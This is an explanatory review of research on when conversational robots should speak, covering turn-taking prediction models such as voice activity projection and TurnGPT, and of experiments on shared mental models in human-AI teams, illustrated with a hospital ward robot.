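| Conversation | Median gap between speakers | Threshold that interrupts half of pauses | Threshold that interrupts a quarter of pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, two people | 0.32 s | 0.40 s | 0.76 s |
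| Video, two people | 0.39 s | 0.50 s | 1.01 s |
| Video, three people | 0.43 s | 0.61 s | 1.13 s |

A robot talking with two nurses could wait 1.13 seconds before every reply, nearly three times the usual gap between speakers, and still interrupt at one pause in four. A shorter wait would make its replies faster but cause more interruptions. No waiting time solves both problems, because the pauses within a speaker's turn and the gaps between speakers overlap so much in length.

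### Voice activity projection

A robot could instead predict who will be talking over the next couple of seconds. Ekstedt and Skantze (2022), in *Voice Activity Projection*, built a model that does this for two speakers:

1. The model takes in the sound of the conversation, along with a record of who is talking now and how much each person has talked so far.
2. It divides the next two seconds into intervals of 200, 400, 600 and 800 milliseconds. The later intervals are longer because the more distant future is harder to predict.
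3. Each speaker is either talking or silent in each interval. Two speakers and four intervals make eight yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns.
4. The model gives each pattern a probability, and the software adds up the probabilities of patterns that mean the same thing.

Ekstedt and Skantze trained the model on about 2,000 telephone conversations. Nobody has to label the training data by hand, because the recording shows what happened in the next two seconds.

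Suppose the nurse has just fallen silent. She counts as the next speaker in any pattern where she talks in the last two intervals and the robot is silent throughout. She may be talking or silent in each of the first two intervals, so there are four such patterns. Another four make the robot the next speaker. If the nurse's patterns have a total probability of 0.42 and the robot's have 0.28, then

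P(nurse speaks next) = 0.42 / (0.42 + 0.28) = 60%.

The other 0.30 belongs to patterns left out of the comparison, such as both talking at once. The result is a forecast of what two people would do, so the robot's 40% is the chance that a person in its place would speak now.

The software can find backchannels in the same way, by adding up the probabilities of the patterns in which the listener makes a short sound early on and the original speaker is the one talking at the end. Predicting whole patterns gave a score of 0.723 for upcoming backchannels, compared with 0.685 for a model that predicted each interval separately. A model of the second kind can give the same probability to a person talking in every other interval as to one talking steadily, although the first hardly ever happens.

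These are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions that are right with the share of real events that the model catches. At predicting during a silence whether the speaker would change, the model scored 0.899. Always guessing that the speaker will go on already scores 0.843, because the same person resumes after most silences. On changes of speaker alone, the model scored 0.510. If its false alarms and misses were equally common, about half of the changes it predicted would not happen, and it would miss about half of the real ones.

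### TurnGPT

The words also show whether someone has finished. TurnGPT is a version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI that predicts the next word in a text. Ekstedt and Skantze added speaker-change markers to its vocabulary and trained it further on dialogues without punctuation. After each word, the probability the model assigns to a marker is its estimate of whether the turn could end there.

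TurnGPT can use earlier turns as well as grammar. In an invented example from the paper, one person mentions meeting somebody in the park yesterday, and the other asks when they will meet again. The question is already grammatical without "again", and an older type of neural network gave a fairly high probability that it would end there. TurnGPT didn't, presumably because the two have already met, so a question about their next meeting needs "again".

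TurnGPT reached a balanced accuracy of 82.3% on spontaneous speech, compared with 74.8% for the older network. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real turn endings that the model detects and the share of other words that it correctly passes over. In the telephone part of the data, a turn had 28 words on average. If both shares were 82.3%, the model would raise about five false alarms in the 27 words before each real ending. Most would do no harm if the robot also waited for a short silence. Some aren't really mistakes, because the second rule lets others speak at the end of a unit but doesn't require it, and in the recording nobody did.

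When a robot should speak may also depend on what it plans to say. In *Response-conditioned Turn-taking Prediction* (2023), a version of TurnGPT takes the next reply as input, ahead of the conversation, and estimates where the current turn will end. Suppose the nurse says "Take these down to the lab" and pauses. The robot can speak at once if it plans to reply "The lift is out of order", but it should wait if it plans to ask when the samples are due, because she may be about to say. In training, the reply comes from the recording, but a robot in use would have to draft one while the nurse is still talking, much as people do.

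### A pause in the middle of a sentence

Each predictor has a weakness that appears when a speaker hesitates. Suppose the nurse wants to say, "Take the red samples down to the lab after the ten o'clock infusion."

If she pauses after "lab" to check the time, the words so far make a complete instruction, so TurnGPT is likely to treat the turn as finished. The robot would then set off without the infusion. Voice activity projection may do better, because she probably keeps her voice level or stretches the last word. *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* (Ekstedt and Skantze, 2022) tested the model on altered recordings and found that it had learned to use prosody (the melody, loudness and rhythm of speech), including in utterances designed to depend on it.

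If she pauses after "down to the" to bend over and read a label, and her voice drops as she does so, voice activity projection may wrongly predict that her turn is over. TurnGPT avoids this error, since hardly any instruction ends in "the". But TurnGPT gets no information about time, so its estimate is the same a tenth of a second after the word as it is five seconds later, when she has plainly been called away and the robot should ask where to go.

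A robot could combine the two models and speak only when both the voice and the words suggest that the speaker has finished. That would handle both pauses, but the robot would respond more slowly whenever either model missed a real ending. If she pauses after "lab" and her voice happens to drop, both models will be wrong. If the robot repeats the instruction before it leaves, she at least has a chance to add the rest.

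### Groups of three or more

When two people talk, a finished turn normally passes to the other person. In a group, the robot also has to work out who will speak next, and the number of patterns grows quickly. With four intervals per speaker, there are 2¹² = 4,096 patterns for three speakers and 65,536 for four.

Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, were the first to extend voice activity projection to three people. Forecasting four intervals took too much computer memory, so they kept only the first two, which left 64 patterns but shortened the forecast to 0.6 seconds. They recorded 18 groups of three Japanese speakers, with a separate microphone for each person. In free discussion, a model trained on such discussions correctly predicted the next speaker 62.4% of the time, compared with 55.6% for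 always guessing the last speaker. When one person did the telling and the others mainly listened, the figures were 87.5% and 81.3%.

The test left out short replies and overlapping speech, although people spoke at the same time for about a third of the time in the free discussions. A morning handover on a ward is probably more like these discussions than like one person telling a story.

Qi and Skantze avoid the growth in patterns by giving people roles. Their model, MuVAP, tracks only the person who has talked most in the last two seconds and whichever of the others will talk most in the next two, so it needs the same 136 patterns for a group of any size. It uses one microphone and one camera, which suits a robot better than a microphone on every person, and it matches the voice to a face in the picture.

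MuVAP predicted the next speaker correctly 66.6% of the time with two people and 50.8% with three, where random guessing would give 50% and 33.3%. Some errors occur because it doesn't always identify who has just been speaking. When Qi and Skantze gave it this information, its accuracy rose to 70.2% and 54.7%. The remaining errors arise when the current speaker doesn't choose who goes next, so the next speaker is whoever decides to start. Qi and Skantze think this may be impossible to predict. MuVAP can also take up to two seconds to recognise a new speaker, which is longer than many useful replies last.

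### Faces, gaze and the person addressed

Adding visual signals to audio doesn't always improve turn-taking predictions. In *Voice Activity Projection Model with Multimodal Encoders*, Saga and Pelachaud (2025) compared several combinations of signals on seven hours of video calls in French. Measurements of facial muscle movements raised balanced accuracy in predicting whether the speaker would change from 71.2% to 75.8%, but adding head angle, gaze and body position lowered it to 73.5%. Images of the face improved backchannel prediction from 43.4% to 50.6%, which is about what guessing would achieve. Gaze was always added together with head and body position, so the results don't show the effect of gaze alone.

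In *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Turn-Taking in Social Robots*, Cano, Pérez and colleagues (2026) started from models that other researchers had trained to detect speakers or recognise speech from sound and video. On a larger set of calls in English, French and German, their best version scored 0.97 on predicting whether the speaker would change in a silence. The same design scored between 0.82 and 0.84 when trained and tested on one of these languages at a time, so the highest figure may depend a good deal on the data. It scored only 0.45 on backchannels, while an earlier system had reached 0.71 on the same collection.

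How researchers define a backchannel may be part of the problem. In voice activity projection, it is any isolated speech lasting up to a second, whatever the words are. If a robot announces that it is coming through and a nurse shouts "Stop!", the shout fits that definition as well as "mhm" does. A robot that carries on when it hears a backchannel would need to recognise the word before treating a short sound as encouragement.

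Predicting who will speak next is also different from working out who is being addressed. Suppose a porter and the robot are both beside the nurse when she says "Can you take these down?" The porter may well answer first even if she meant the robot. The porter would then be the right answer for a model trained to predict the next speaker, and the samples might stay on the counter while the porter and the robot each leave the job to the other.

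Gaze is an obvious clue, and Stivers and colleagues found that people answered sooner when the questioner was looking at them. But Levinson and Torreira say it has been hard to show that speakers hand over the turn by looking back at the listener, perhaps because people also use gaze to open and close longer stretches of talk. On the ward, the nurse may also be looking at the samples. The robot would do better to consider names and the task along with her gaze. For example, a request to climb a ladder is clearly not for a robot on wheels. If these clues conflict, the robot can ask whether she was speaking to it.

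### Speech models that listen while speaking

The predictors described so far are separate parts that tell a dialogue system when to start speaking. Speech-to-speech models can do without them. A model such as Moshi keeps receiving sound while it produces its own, and its output can be silence. It learns when to be quiet the same way it learns what to say. This lets it stop when somebody interrupts, or murmur "mhm" without waiting for a turn.

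Saga and Pelachaud describe conversation with these models as very natural, but note that researchers are still trying to explain how the models work internally. This matters in a hospital, where an engineer using voice activity projection can see that the robot spoke because the forecast passed 70%, and can raise the threshold to 80%. A model that produces speech directly has no such setting unless its designers add one.

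A fair benchmark for these models has to cover at least four situations: a pause in which the model should stay quiet, a finished turn that it should answer promptly, a moment for a backchannel, and an interruption to which it should yield. The scores should be reported together, because a model that replies to every silence would score perfectly on finished turns and fail on every pause. Recorded speech works reasonably well for testing the first two situations. It works much less well for interruptions, because the recorded speaker was not interrupting the model being tested and can't react to its response.

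### From a forecast to a decision to speak

All these scores measure how well a model predicts conversations it took no part in. A robot that speaks changes the conversation. If it interrupts after "lab", the nurse may never mention the infusion, whereas on the recording she mentions it whatever the model predicts.

People also talk differently to machines. Elmers and colleagues say that poor turn-taking has led users of spoken dialogue systems to adopt an unnatural style, with false starts before the system begins to speak. A model trained on friends chatting may therefore misjudge a nurse who has learned to give a robot short orders and then wait. Recordings made with a robot in the room don't necessarily show how people talk to robots. Cano and colleagues tested their model on an existing collection of conversations held in front of Haru, a social robot, and it scored 0.85 on changes of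 speaker. But Haru only introduced the exchanges, and the people then talked to each other.

A correct forecast also leaves open what the robot should do. Suppose speaking at a real opening is worth v, cutting somebody off costs c, and staying silent is worth 0. If p is the chance of an opening, the robot should speak when

p × v > (1 − p) × c, which means p > c / (v + c).

The earlier forecast gave a 40% chance that a person in the robot's place would speak. Whether the robot should speak at 40% depends on what it has to say. If an interruption does 4 units of harm, a report that the battery is at half charge might do 1 unit of good. The robot should then speak only when the chance is above 80%, so it should wait. A warning that the samples are about to spoil might do 16 units of good, which lowers the threshold to 20%, so the robot should speak.

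A language-model agent in a group discussion must decide at every opening whether to speak, and saying nothing is often best. The second rule would allow it to start whenever nobody else does. Since it can draft a reply within moments, it could easily take far more than its share of the turns. It therefore needs to estimate whether its reply would add anything, as well as predict when it could speak.

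Cano, Pérez and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation*, propose how the robot Haru could use each forecast when helping two people talk to each other. If the speaker is likely to continue, Haru would keep looking at that person. If a change of speaker is coming, it would get ready to look at the next speaker. It would not respond to a backchannel. After a long silence, or when one person has dominated, it would turn to the quieter person before prompting them or leaving room for a reply. They have yet to test this design with users.

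Researchers have already run audio-only versions of these models on robots, including one in a shopping mall. Cano and colleagues knew of no robot that had used a comparable audio-visual system in live conversation. They warn that the time needed to process video could cancel out the benefit of predicting early. They propose to test whether a robot that predicts turns makes fewer inappropriate interventions than one that waits for silence, starting with one person and one robot.

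## Laboratory experiments on shared mental models

To test whether a team does better work when its members understand the job in compatible ways, researchers give the team a task, measure or change how much of that understanding its members share, and count what they get done. Researchers can't test this with recordings alone, though they can use them to check whether a robot would have spoken at the right moment.

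The experiments began with all-human teams. In *The Influence of Shared Mental Models on Team Process and Performance*, Mathieu, Heffner and colleagues (2000) had 56 pairs of undergraduates fly missions in a combat flight simulator. Each student rated how closely various features of the task were related, and did the same for aspects of teamwork. A simple measure of the similarity between two members' models is the correlation between their ratings, which is 1 when the ratings rise and fall together exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose two nurses rate the six pairings of four ideas, such as "lift" and "late samples", from 1 to 7. If one gives 7, 2, 6, 1, 5 and 3 and the other gives 6, 1, 7, 2, 5 and 3, the correlation is 0.93. Pairs of students with more similar models performed better, and how well the pairs coordinated could explain the link.

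*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 231 correlations from 65 studies of team cognition, which includes shared mental models and related measures. Team cognition had a correlation of about 0.4 with performance, and about the same with teamwork behaviour such as coordination. It would therefore account for about 16% (0.4 squared) of the differences in performance. That is a substantial link, but like Lim and Klein's results for combat teams, it doesn't show that one causes the other. Experiments with robots can test cause more directly, because an engineer can give two robots a shared model or take it away.

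### Two robots with one knowledge base

Gervits, Thurston and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Genuine Robot Teammates*, did this with the logical framework for storing beliefs, goals and duties. Each participant stood in a virtual-reality room that displayed the inside of a spacecraft orbiting Mars. The participant's main job was to mark rocks and radiation zones on a map as a rover on the planet announced their positions, one a minute. Meanwhile, fuel tubes in the spacecraft's three wings kept getting damaged. The participant had to switch off a damaged tube, get one of two simulated robots to repair it, and switch it on again.

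The robots followed the same rules in both versions of the experiment. A robot looked for damaged tubes in its wing, drove to the worst one and repaired it if it was off. If the tube was still on, the robot told the participant and went to the next. When it had finished, it left for a wing that its records listed as having no robot. It also obeyed spoken orders.

In one version the two robots shared a knowledge base, and in the other each had its own. If robot 2 moves to the Beta wing, robot 1 has that information at once with a shared knowledge base and heads for Gamma. With separate ones, robot 1 may have an outdated entry for robot 2 and follow it to Beta, wasting a trip of about 30 seconds. The robots could not talk to each other, so only the participant could correct the entry. Participants knew they could pass on such updates, but they generally didn't.

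| Measure | Separate knowledge | Shared knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged tubes repaired | 35% | 54% |
| Map accuracy | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Length of trial | 516 s | 689 s |
| Average time to repair a tube | 160 s | 138 s |
| Instructions the robots could interpret and act on | 50% | 50% |
| Workload rating | 4.24 | 4.12 |

A longer trial is better because a team that repaired nothing would finish after 326 seconds. Only the differences in the first three rows were statistically significant. Each group had only 13 people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Based on the published averages and spreads, the true difference in repairs could plausibly be between 8 and 30 percentage points.

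The equal share of usable instructions suggests that people in the shared-knowledge group weren't simply better at talking to robots. The workload ratings are harder to interpret. People with better-coordinated robots probably turned the attention they saved to the map and to more repairs, as Gervits and colleagues had predicted. But everyone filled in the questionnaire after the busiest part of the trial, which may have hidden a difference in workload.

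The robots shared knowledge with each other but kept no record of what the person knew. Gervits and colleagues suggest that the person's understanding of the task also moved closer to the robots', because either robot could answer questions using what both had found. But they report elsewhere that people seldom asked about the state of the task, so most of the gain probably came from the robots not interfering with each other. That would be useful on a ward with two delivery robots, but it is not evidence that a robot and a nurse work better when they understand each other.

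The analysis also excludes 10 of the 36 participants, two of them because of technical problems. Gervits and colleagues excluded the other eight because their trial ended within a minute of the shortest possible time, because they scored zero on the map, or both. They concluded that these people had not followed the instructions, which is plausible, but trial length and map accuracy were also outcomes the experiment was meant to compare. Excluding these people would hide part of the benefit of sharing if separate knowledge bases left some of them so busy that they gave up on the map, but would exaggerate the benefit if most of the eight had robots with shared knowledge. Gervits and colleagues do not report how many of the excluded people were in each group.

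### Swapping jobs with a robot

Human teams often train by swapping jobs, so that each member learns what the others need. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013), in *Human-Robot Cross-Training*, tried this with a person who placed screws and a robot that drilled them. Some people like to place every screw before the drilling starts, and others want the robot to drill each one straight away. The person and the robot practiced in a virtual workspace, taking turns at each job. The robot learned to predict the person's next move when the person placed screws, and learned how the person wanted the drilling done when the person drilled.

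The experiment had 36 participants. The comparison group taught the robot by rewarding good actions and penalising bad ones. When everyone then worked with a real robot, the people who had swapped jobs spent 71% more time moving at the same time as the robot than the comparison group did, and 41% less time idle. They also trusted the robot more.

Here the robot did build a model of the person, so the experiment comes closer to the original idea of a shared mental model. But the person also tried the robot's job, so the improvement may have come from the robot's better predictions, the person's better understanding of drilling, or both. The experiment also compared this method with only one other way of teaching a robot.

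### Learning where an AI makes mistakes

A person who takes advice from an AI system needs to know when the advice is likely to be wrong. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe an experiment in which people could earn more if they had this knowledge. People recruited online inspected objects from an imaginary production line. For each object, they could accept an AI's verdict on whether it was defective or work out the answer themselves. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and working out the answer earned nothing.

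The AI was right 80% of the time. Somebody who always accepted its verdict would therefore earn, on average,

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents per object.

Someone who knew exactly when the AI was wrong would accept only its correct verdicts and earn, on average, 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per verdict. Knowing only that the AI was 80% accurate was worth nothing in this game, so all the profit came from knowing which 20% of verdicts to reject.

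Bansal and colleagues then changed the pattern of the mistakes. In the easiest versions, the AI always failed on objects with a simple combination of visible features. In harder versions, the combination was more complicated, or the AI failed on such objects only some of the time. People did worse in the harder versions. Suppose a scheduling program is always wrong about patients who arrive by helicopter. Nurses would soon learn to check those cases, but they wouldn't know which cases to check if the program made the same number of mistakes at random.

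Software updates can also make this knowledge out of date. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI could lower the team's performance if it made new mistakes in cases where people had learned to trust it. If a hospital's supplier replaced the model behind its scheduling program every few months, the nurses would have to relearn its weaknesses each time. People in the game also found out immediately whether they had been right, which rarely happens on a ward. According to *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), little earlier work had compared different patterns of AI mistakes.

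The game tested only the person's model of the AI. *Shared Mental Models in Human-Agent Team Decision Making* (Walsh, 2023) studied pairs in which one or both members had a model of the other. One-way models had mixed effects on performance, while two-way models improved it. Shared models also made decisions faster and more accurate. These results are some of the most direct support for the idea that the nurse and the program should each have a model of the other.

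### Teams with an AI member

An added difficulty in teams of three or more is that an AI member can change how the people treat each other. The experiment with a software crew member that never volunteered information is one of a series by McNeese, Demir and Cooke. In *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018), they and a colleague compared 30 three-member crews flying a simulated drone. Each crew had a navigator, a photographer and a pilot. The pilot was a computer program in ten crews, a novice in another ten, and a trained experimenter in the other ten.

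The crews with the experienced pilot did best. Those with the software did about as well overall as those with a novice, but processed targets less efficiently. *AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, summarises a related analysis as finding that the software crews did worse than both kinds of human crew. The results may differ because the two analyses used different measures of performance.

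The crews' communication helps to explain the results. A member can "push" information by offering it or "pull" it by asking for it. Crews with the software pilot did less of both, although one might expect people to ask for more when a teammate offers little. In another study that Schmutz and colleagues describe, practice at coordination improved teams' performance when equipment failed, especially in teams that had been doing badly. The software pilot could use only restricted language, so these experiments are better evidence about the effects of a silent teammate than about what a modern language model can do.

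McNeese and colleagues also compared four kinds of team in a simulated emergency-response task: all people, two people with one AI, one person with two AIs, and all AI. The mixed teams performed worst and the all-AI teams best. People in all-human teams also had more similar mental models than people in mixed teams. Since the all-human and all-AI teams both did better than the mixed ones, the problem seems to come from combining people and AI rather than from the ability of either. The all-AI teams may have scored highest only because the task suited software.

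In *Let's Think Together!*, Schelble and colleagues used a similar simulation, NeoCITIES, in which three team members allocate scarce emergency services under time pressure. They compared all-human teams with teams that had one or two AI members. In every kind of team, members built up their understanding gradually, and communication sped this up. The mixed teams gained particularly from messages about actions and from stating their goals openly. But their members trusted the AI less, felt that the team shared less understanding, and varied in how similar their mental models were.

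Some of the effect comes from what people expect of an AI, not from how well it communicates. Musick and colleagues interviewed people who had worked either in a human team or with what they believed was an AI. The second group complained that the AI was hard to communicate with and got in the way of a shared understanding, but Schmutz and colleagues point out that the "AI" was actually another person. Nurses might therefore tell a hospital robot less than they would tell a colleague, even if the robot communicates well.

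An AI member can also make people try less hard. Schmutz and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who replaced one player in a team video game with an AI. Coordination failures increased and performance fell, partly because the remaining players put in less effort. The effect was strongest in teams of low or medium skill. A researcher who saw only the lower score might blame a poor shared mental model, even if the players understood each other well enough and had left the work to the AI.

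Demir, McNeese and Cooke tried to change the shared model directly, in search-and-rescue missions in the video game Minecraft. They varied how much the two members of a pair knew about each other's work, and whether the one inside the building, who played the robot, could speak freely or only in three-word phrases. According to the survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), both natural language and a strong shared model improved performance. Because a person played the robot, the experiment shows what a robot would gain from better language and knowledge if it could use them as well as a person does.

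### Language models and common ground

Language models removed the three-word limit, but fluent speech does not guarantee that two parties understand each other. In conversation, people ask what somebody meant, confirm that they have understood, and correct themselves when a reply shows that they haven't. Linguists call these grounding acts because they add to common ground. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh and colleagues (2024) took conversations between people, such as lessons and emotional-support chats, and had language models write some of the turns. The models used about three-quarters fewer grounding acts than the people did. In a study of real chat logs a year later, Shaikh and colleagues found that models were a third as likely as people to start a clarification.

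Later results are more mixed. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which people and AI systems came to use the same names for objects during their conversations. It also cites Wu and colleagues (2025), who adapted models to interact in ways that build common ground and found that collaboration improved. But a model can repeat a person's words without understanding them, so Poelitz and colleagues designed a task that people and models can finish only by coordinating their actions.

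In one experiment, a Helper saw a picture of four patterned tiles, and a Worker had to rebuild the arrangement from a set of 24 tiles, many of them alike, by following the Helper's typed instructions. Each of 40 people did a practice puzzle and then four more with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as their partner. Half the people were Helpers and half were Workers. In half of the sessions, the Helper also received a snapshot of the Worker's board whenever the Worker reported a move. The same tiles came up in all four puzzles, so a pair that had agreed to call one tile "the spiral" should have needed fewer words for it next time.

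Pairs with the snapshots rebuilt the pattern correctly more often, as human pairs had in earlier research. Unlike human pairs, they did not get more accurate with practice. People who gave instructions and could see the board did shorten their descriptions, soon writing just "the checkerboard". GPT-4.1 kept writing "the pink piece with a checkerboard pattern" long after it was clear which tile this was.

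Pairs with GPT-4.1 asked fewer questions and made fewer corrections in the sessions without snapshots than in those with them. This was the biggest surprise, because human pairs who can't see each other's work usually make up for it by asking and correcting more. In one exchange, a person placed a tile and asked, "is that right?" The model replied that it could not see the board and moved on to the next tile instead of asking for a description. In another session, a person told the model to rotate a tile by 90 degrees and had to give the same correction in the next puzzle.

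People also adapted to the model more than it adapted to them. The software needed a tile's identification number to move it, and GPT-4.1 mentioned these numbers in its messages. People then began to write "ID16" instead of describing the tile. Agreeing on a name in this way may have reduced errors, but some people had to memorise the numbers from one puzzle to the next. Similarly, a nurse who learns to call the laboratory hatch "waypoint 7" because her robot does so shares a name with it, but she has done more of the adapting.

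Poelitz and colleagues stress that the results apply to GPT-4.1. They used a newer model, GPT-5.2, to classify the messages. Their study had no pairs of people using the same typed interface, so some of the contrast with human pairs may come from typing instead of talking, or from how people treat a machine. They cite an experiment by Corti and Gillespie (2016), in which people were less willing to repair a misunderstanding when they thought their partner was an AI.

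### Predicting what a partner has in mind

A model that asks few questions could still be a good partner if it could work out what people are thinking. To test this in *Humans' ALMANAC*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) first had to find out what people were thinking at each step of a joint task. They recorded 25 pairs of people doing the Map Task, a standard exercise in which a guide describes a route by text message and a follower draws it. In 13 of the sessions, the guide could see the drawing in progress.

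Each person reported aloud a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way along the route, saying what they thought the team's goal was, what their partner intended and what they were doing themselves. Each interruption took 10 to 20 seconds. After the session, they labelled each of their own actions with what had been in their minds at the time, using screenshots and their earlier reports as reminders. This produced 2,987 labelled actions.

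People reported more agreement with their partners when the guide could see the drawing, but here too, more agreement did not mean more accuracy. On average, 65% of the squares in the drawings lay on the correct route when the guide could watch, compared with 67% when the guide could not. In the tile puzzle, snapshots did improve the result. One possible reason for the difference is that the pairs in the Map Task had no time limit and could correct each other in words, which the pairs with GPT-4.1 often failed to do.

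Chen and colleagues then had six language models predict the labels from the preceding messages and actions. The table shows the range of scores across the models and the two viewing conditions. The last column shows the share of actions in the test sessions that had the most common label, with guides and followers combined.

| What the model had to predict | Guides | Followers | Commonest label |
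|---|---|---|---|
| The person's view of the team's goal | 35–56% | 55–88% | 57% |
| The person's view of the partner's intent | 34–58% | 67–84% | 65% |
| The person's own reasoning | 23–33% | 52–70% | 42% |

Followers were easier to predict, probably because they were mostly carrying out instructions that the model had also received. For guides, every score was lower than the share of the most common label, "executing the agreed plan", so a program that always gave that answer might have predicted their reasoning better than any of the six models did. This isn't certain, because guides may have used the labels in different proportions from followers. Still, the scores for guides are not evidence that the models could work out much of what guides were thinking.

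A small version of Alibaba's Qwen, which Chen and colleagues had trained on part of the data, got the best results for followers. It did better than much larger models that had only received instructions. Some of this advantage may come from learning how often each label occurs, which a model can do without learning anything about people's minds.

Giving GPT-5.5 the follower's own labels of their thinking only slightly improved its predictions of the type of action the follower would take next. Accuracy rose from 56% to 58% when the guide could see the drawing, and from 59% to 61% when the guide could not. Either the labels leave out most of what determines the next action, or the model cannot make full use of them. The people also supplied many of the labels from memory, and may have given tidier reasons than they had at the time.

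A team could avoid some of this guesswork by writing its shared model down. Programmers do this for AI coding agents with context files, which describe how a project is organised and what conventions it follows. Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating AGENTS.md* that these files did not generally improve the agents' success at their tasks. A coding agent can read the project itself, so a file that repeats what is already there only gives it more to read. A written note is more likely to help when it contains something the agent can't look up, for example that the night porter keeps the only key to hatch B.

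### Measuring what members share

These experiments use the same term for quite different measurements.

| Experiment | What the researchers compared | Source of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Flight-simulator pairs | Two people's models of the task and the team | Their ratings of how ideas are related |
| Spacecraft robots | Robots with one knowledge base or two | None, because the software fixed the amount of sharing |
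| Swapping jobs | The robot's predictions and the person's choices | Moves during training |
| Production line | A person's idea of the AI's mistakes and the actual mistakes | Decisions to accept or reject its advice |
| Emergency response | Team members' mental models | Tests of similarity and people's own impressions |
| Tile puzzle | The words and corrections that each side used | Message logs |
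| Map Task | Each person's view of the goal, the partner and their own reasoning | Reports during and after the task |

Rating scales work well for two people but much less well for a robot, whose knowledge base may have no entry for how closely "lift" and "late samples" are related. A language model will easily fill in the scale, but its ratings may not match its behavior. It may rate the two ideas as closely related and still send the samples to a lift that is out of order. These problems help explain why *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* found it unclear how researchers should quantify sharing once an AI joins the team.

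Messages are easier to compare because people and machines both produce them. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) proposes using team members' words to estimate how much their mental models overlap. The tile puzzle shows the weakness of this method. Shared vocabulary was small and shrank with practice, but people were also saying less, and two partners who understand each other well may hardly need to name anything. Shared words can also overstate the overlap, since "ID16" would count as shared vocabulary even if one partner had forgotten which tile it was.

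Decisions are harder to misread. Participants in the production-line game did not have to explain the AI's weaknesses, because those who understood them earned more. But this kind of measure also reflects everything else that affects a decision. A cautious player who rejects most of the AI's advice will earn little, even with a perfect understanding of its weaknesses.

The timing of questions also matters. Questions asked after a task rely on memory, while questions asked during it interrupt the work and may prompt people to think about their partner when they otherwise wouldn't. For later studies, Gervits and colleagues recommend freezing the task and asking people about its current state, as human-factors researchers have done since the 1980s. Researchers can then compare the answers with the task's actual state and with each other.

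It also matters whose knowledge the questions cover. The National Academies use a definition of team situation awareness that requires every member to have the knowledge their own responsibilities call for. If a ward's program, both robots and the pharmacist have the new time for a scan but the nurse moving the patient does not, the average similarity score will be high, but the ward will not meet this definition and the patient will be late.

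The experiments are still useful, but these problems limit how far their results can be combined. In 2024 Schmutz and colleagues knew of no study that had quantitatively linked shared mental models in human-AI teams to performance. That seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiment and Walsh's results. But the spacecraft experiment, at least, changed what the robots shared and compared the outcomes, without measuring how closely a person's model matched a machine's. To fill the gap, researchers would have to measure that match in many teams, check both models against the facts, and test whether the teams with the most closely matched and accurate models performed best.

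## Laboratory experiments on turn-taking with robots

A partner with a good mental model can still speak or reach at the wrong moment. Recordings can't show how people react when a robot gets the timing wrong. In live conversation, the robot also needs time to produce a reply, no matter how well it predicts when to speak.

### Preparing a reply before the person finishes

In *Applying General Turn-taking Models to Conversational Human-Robot Interaction*, Skantze and Irfan (2025) combined two turn-taking models, TurnGPT, which uses words, and voice activity projection, which uses sound. They ran the combined system on Furhat, a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask. Each of 39 native English speakers talked for seven minutes with this version of the robot and seven minutes with a version that relied on silence to judge when to speak. One conversation was about when lying is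 acceptable and the other about when a robot should disobey. Skantze and Irfan chose these questions because they make people stop and think.

The silence-based version waited for about one second of silence. A language model then took about half a second to write a reply, and the speech software took another second to turn it into speech, so people heard the reply roughly 2.5 seconds after they stopped talking. They could not interrupt this version, and a red light showed when it wasn't listening.

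The combined version started work earlier:

1. Speech recognition software passes on the words while the person is still talking.
2. If TurnGPT gives at least a 20% chance that the turn could end there, or if 0.2 seconds pass without new words, the language model starts a tentative reply.
3. If the person adds something that changes the meaning, the software cancels the reply and starts another. If the addition changes little, it keeps the reply.
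4. The robot may speak once voice activity projection has forecast a change of speaker for at least 0.5 seconds. If the forecast still points to the person, the robot waits longer, for a time that depends on TurnGPT's estimate but never exceeds 3 seconds.

If the nurse says "Take these down" and stops to read a label, the software might prepare "Where to?" and discard it when she adds "to the lab". The minimum wait keeps the robot from speaking at every short pause, and the maximum wait makes it respond when both predictors have missed the end of her turn.

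The voice activity projection model was trained on both sides of telephone calls, so it needs the robot's voice as well as the person's. Skantze and Irfan therefore fed the robot's speech back into the model. If a pause in that speech might sound like the end of the turn, the robot looked away to show that it had more to say. When the person spoke over the robot, the robot stopped at the end of its current word if the model forecast that the person would go on talking, and carried on if it forecast only a brief "yeah". After an interruption, the software recorded only the words the robot had spoken, so that the language model wouldn't treat the rest as common ground.

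| Measure | Silence-based | Combined predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Median delay before a reply | 2.7 s | 1.5 s |
| Most common delay | 2.6 s | 0.6 s |
| Robot turns that interrupted the person | 16.6% | 6.9% |
| "I felt the robot interrupted me frequently" (median, 1–7) | 6 | 3 |
| "I felt I could interrupt the robot when I wanted to" (median, 1–7) | 1 | 5 |
| "The robot was slow to respond" (median, 1–7) | 3 | 2 |

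Of the 39 people, 27 preferred the combined version, 9 preferred the silence-based one and 3 had no preference. Some of those who preferred the silence-based version said that the red light helped them pace the conversation, while others found it distracting. The difference in the last row was not statistically significant, although the delays differed by more than a second. Skantze and Irfan suggest that people didn't mind waiting because the robot was asking most of the questions. A nurse waiting for a robot to answer a question would probably be less patient.

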